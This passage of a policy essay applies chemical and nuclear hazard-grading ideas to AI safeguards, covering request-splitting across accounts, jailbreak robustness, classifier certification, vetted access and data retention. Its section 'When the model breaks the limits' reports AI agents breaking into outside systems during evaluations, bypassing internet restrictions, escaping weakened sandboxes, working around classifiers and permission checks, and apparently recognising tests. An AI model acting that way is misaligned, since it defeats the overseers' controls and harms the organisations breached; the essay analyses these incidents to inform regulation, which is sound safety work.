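The sum of fractions works for accounts if the developer can link them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people may split a dangerous request into harmless-looking steps or spread it across accounts. Suppose a developer reviews any account that makes 20 borderline requests in a week. Four accounts with 15 requests each would escape review, but together they reach three times the threshold:

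4 × 15 ÷ 20 = 3

The developer can calculate this total only if it knows that one group controls all four accounts. If the group also uses another company's model, neither developer can see the total, just as a seller of radioactive sources cannot see what a customer buys elsewhere. Developers could share warnings about suspicious accounts, though this would somewhat reduce privacy.

Models are harder to add up because capabilities are not quantities. Two models that each have half the knowledge a task requires may have the same half. If several models are equally capable, an attacker needs only the one with the weakest safeguards. FAR.AI found that some safeguards hold up well, while people can jailbreak others quickly and cheaply.

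A regulator could publish each developer's result alongside the weakest result among comparable models. But no developer should get a lower tier because a rival's model is easier to break, since each could then use another's weakness as an excuse.

### Certifying a safeguard without the model

A tester could in principle certify a classifier once and let developers use it with any model, much as a shipper can use one Type A package for many loads. Nachez reports in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic describes the safeguards on Fable 5 as a layer it applies when the model runs, separate from the weights. This at least makes it possible to test the layer separately.

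Independent certification would be useful because the evidence developers give for their own safeguards varies. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reviewed four companies' claims about earlier models. It found decent evidence of robust safeguards from OpenAI and especially Anthropic, almost no information from Google DeepMind, and unexplained "filters" at xAI.

However, a strong model is more like the contents of a Type B package, which authorities approve together with the packaging. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers because the model was more capable, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work. A classifier certified with a weaker model might have left too little margin for Fable 5.1.

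The certificate also has to cover what happens after the classifier blocks a request. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced both models on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 passes blocked biology requests to an older model, Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 scored 0.55 on the virology test and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, so changing models probably removes little virology knowledge. The protection must then come mainly from Opus 5's own safeguards, which a certificate for Fable's classifier would not cover.

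Safeguards also change between versions. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests and 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new version's safeguards are just as robust, but a certificate for Fable 5.1 could not establish that. Each certificate should name the model, classifier and fallback, and expire when any of them changes significantly.

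### Vetting in place of a filter

Vetted access replaces a technical barrier with a procedure, which the hierarchy of controls normally ranks lower. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people can use stolen identities to defeat identity checks, and that vetting may not reliably predict what staff will do later. But the exception is well justified when a filter blocks the research a laboratory needs the model for. GovAI's condition of extra oversight is sensible, and the logs and reviews in tier 2 would provide it.

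Oversight requires records that customers may not want the developer to keep. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it introduced a policy under which it could have to retain all traffic for 30 days. Customers objected, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, and in September Anthropic offered a new system that it says is as private as keeping no data. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports the company's claim that it can still police malicious use. If both claims are right, the new system is an improvement, but someone outside the company should test whether it catches as much misuse as the old policy did.

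### Where the comparison fails

Model weights are very easy to copy, and the owner still has the original afterward. Police can recover a stolen caesium source, but recovering one copy of a model does not show that it was the only one. Weights also do not decay, so waiting never lowers their grade.

A model can also become more capable after it is graded, whereas a chemical stays the same even though scientists sometimes learn more about it and move it to a stricter hazard group. Users can fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools, and the Frontier Model Forum expects AI systems to become better at reproducing some functions of restricted biological tools. An AI grade therefore needs an expiry date. Regrading achieves little once the weights are released, because the developer can no longer add safeguards to the copies.

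Exposure has no agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the required reduction as an occupational hygienist can for a vapour. Suppose a model has 100 million sessions a week and one in a million involves a serious attempt to cause mass harm. A classifier that stops 99% of these 100 attempts would miss one a week. If the true share were ten times higher, it would miss ten. Nobody knows the share or has agreed how many misses are acceptable, so the three exposure bands only rank deployments, without showing how far apart their risks are.

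Attackers, unlike chemical vapours, adapt to the controls used against them. Nuclear security has the same problem, but a thief who finds a gap in one site's fence still has to break into each of the other sites. A universal jailbreak can work for everyone who reads it, on every account, until the developer fixes it. Testers should therefore measure how quickly a developer repairs a safeguard as well as how hard it is to break.

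### When the model breaks the limits

The chemical and nuclear schemes were designed for materials that cannot plan, but several incidents in 2026 showed that AI agents can get past the limits their developers set. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. After investigating, METR reported in August that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on its internet access during training.

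These incidents happened during tests and training, not public use. The exposure bands, which describe who can use the model, would miss them because they don't cover what it can access. In light of the incident disclosures, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around classifiers or broken permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The safeguards failed in these cases even though the model was trying to finish users' tasks and had no independent goal that Anthropic could find.

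Later results look better. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment for running software. A model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than earlier Claude models, so part of the drop may be because it recognised the test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

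The scheme could partly address the problem by treating the model as an adversary. Every training run, evaluation and internal use would need an entry listing the networks, credentials and tools the model can reach. Testers would check whether the barriers hold against a model that is trying to get out. A design basis threat already covers dishonest insiders, but here the insider is a model, which developers replace with a more capable one every few months.

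### The case for a single label

A single label is easier to understand than a two-axis scheme. "Level 3" fits in a headline, and an official can act on it the same day. If the level fixes every safeguard, a developer also has less room to bargain over individual ones. The two-axis scheme needs nine entries for a model with three domains and three kinds of access, and few people outside the industry will read them all.

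The argument about bargaining depends more on timing than on the number of scales. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that developers who commit to their triggers in advance have less room for motivated reasoning once they see the results. Developers can make that commitment whether they use a matrix or a single label. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy stopped specifying which test results would show that a model had passed a biological threshold. Without such tests, even a single label would be open to bargaining.

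Separate scales also let people dispute a control without disputing the hazard class. Anthropic's customers objected to the 30-day retention of their data, and Anthropic could change that policy without anyone having to claim that the model was less dangerous.

Speed is the better argument for a single label. The June suspension covered both versions of the model at once, which is simple and may be right in an emergency, but it presumably cut off the cyberdefenders using Mythos 5. With separate records, a regulator could still suspend every version of a model above a certain grade on the first day, then restore each one once its safeguards passed testing.
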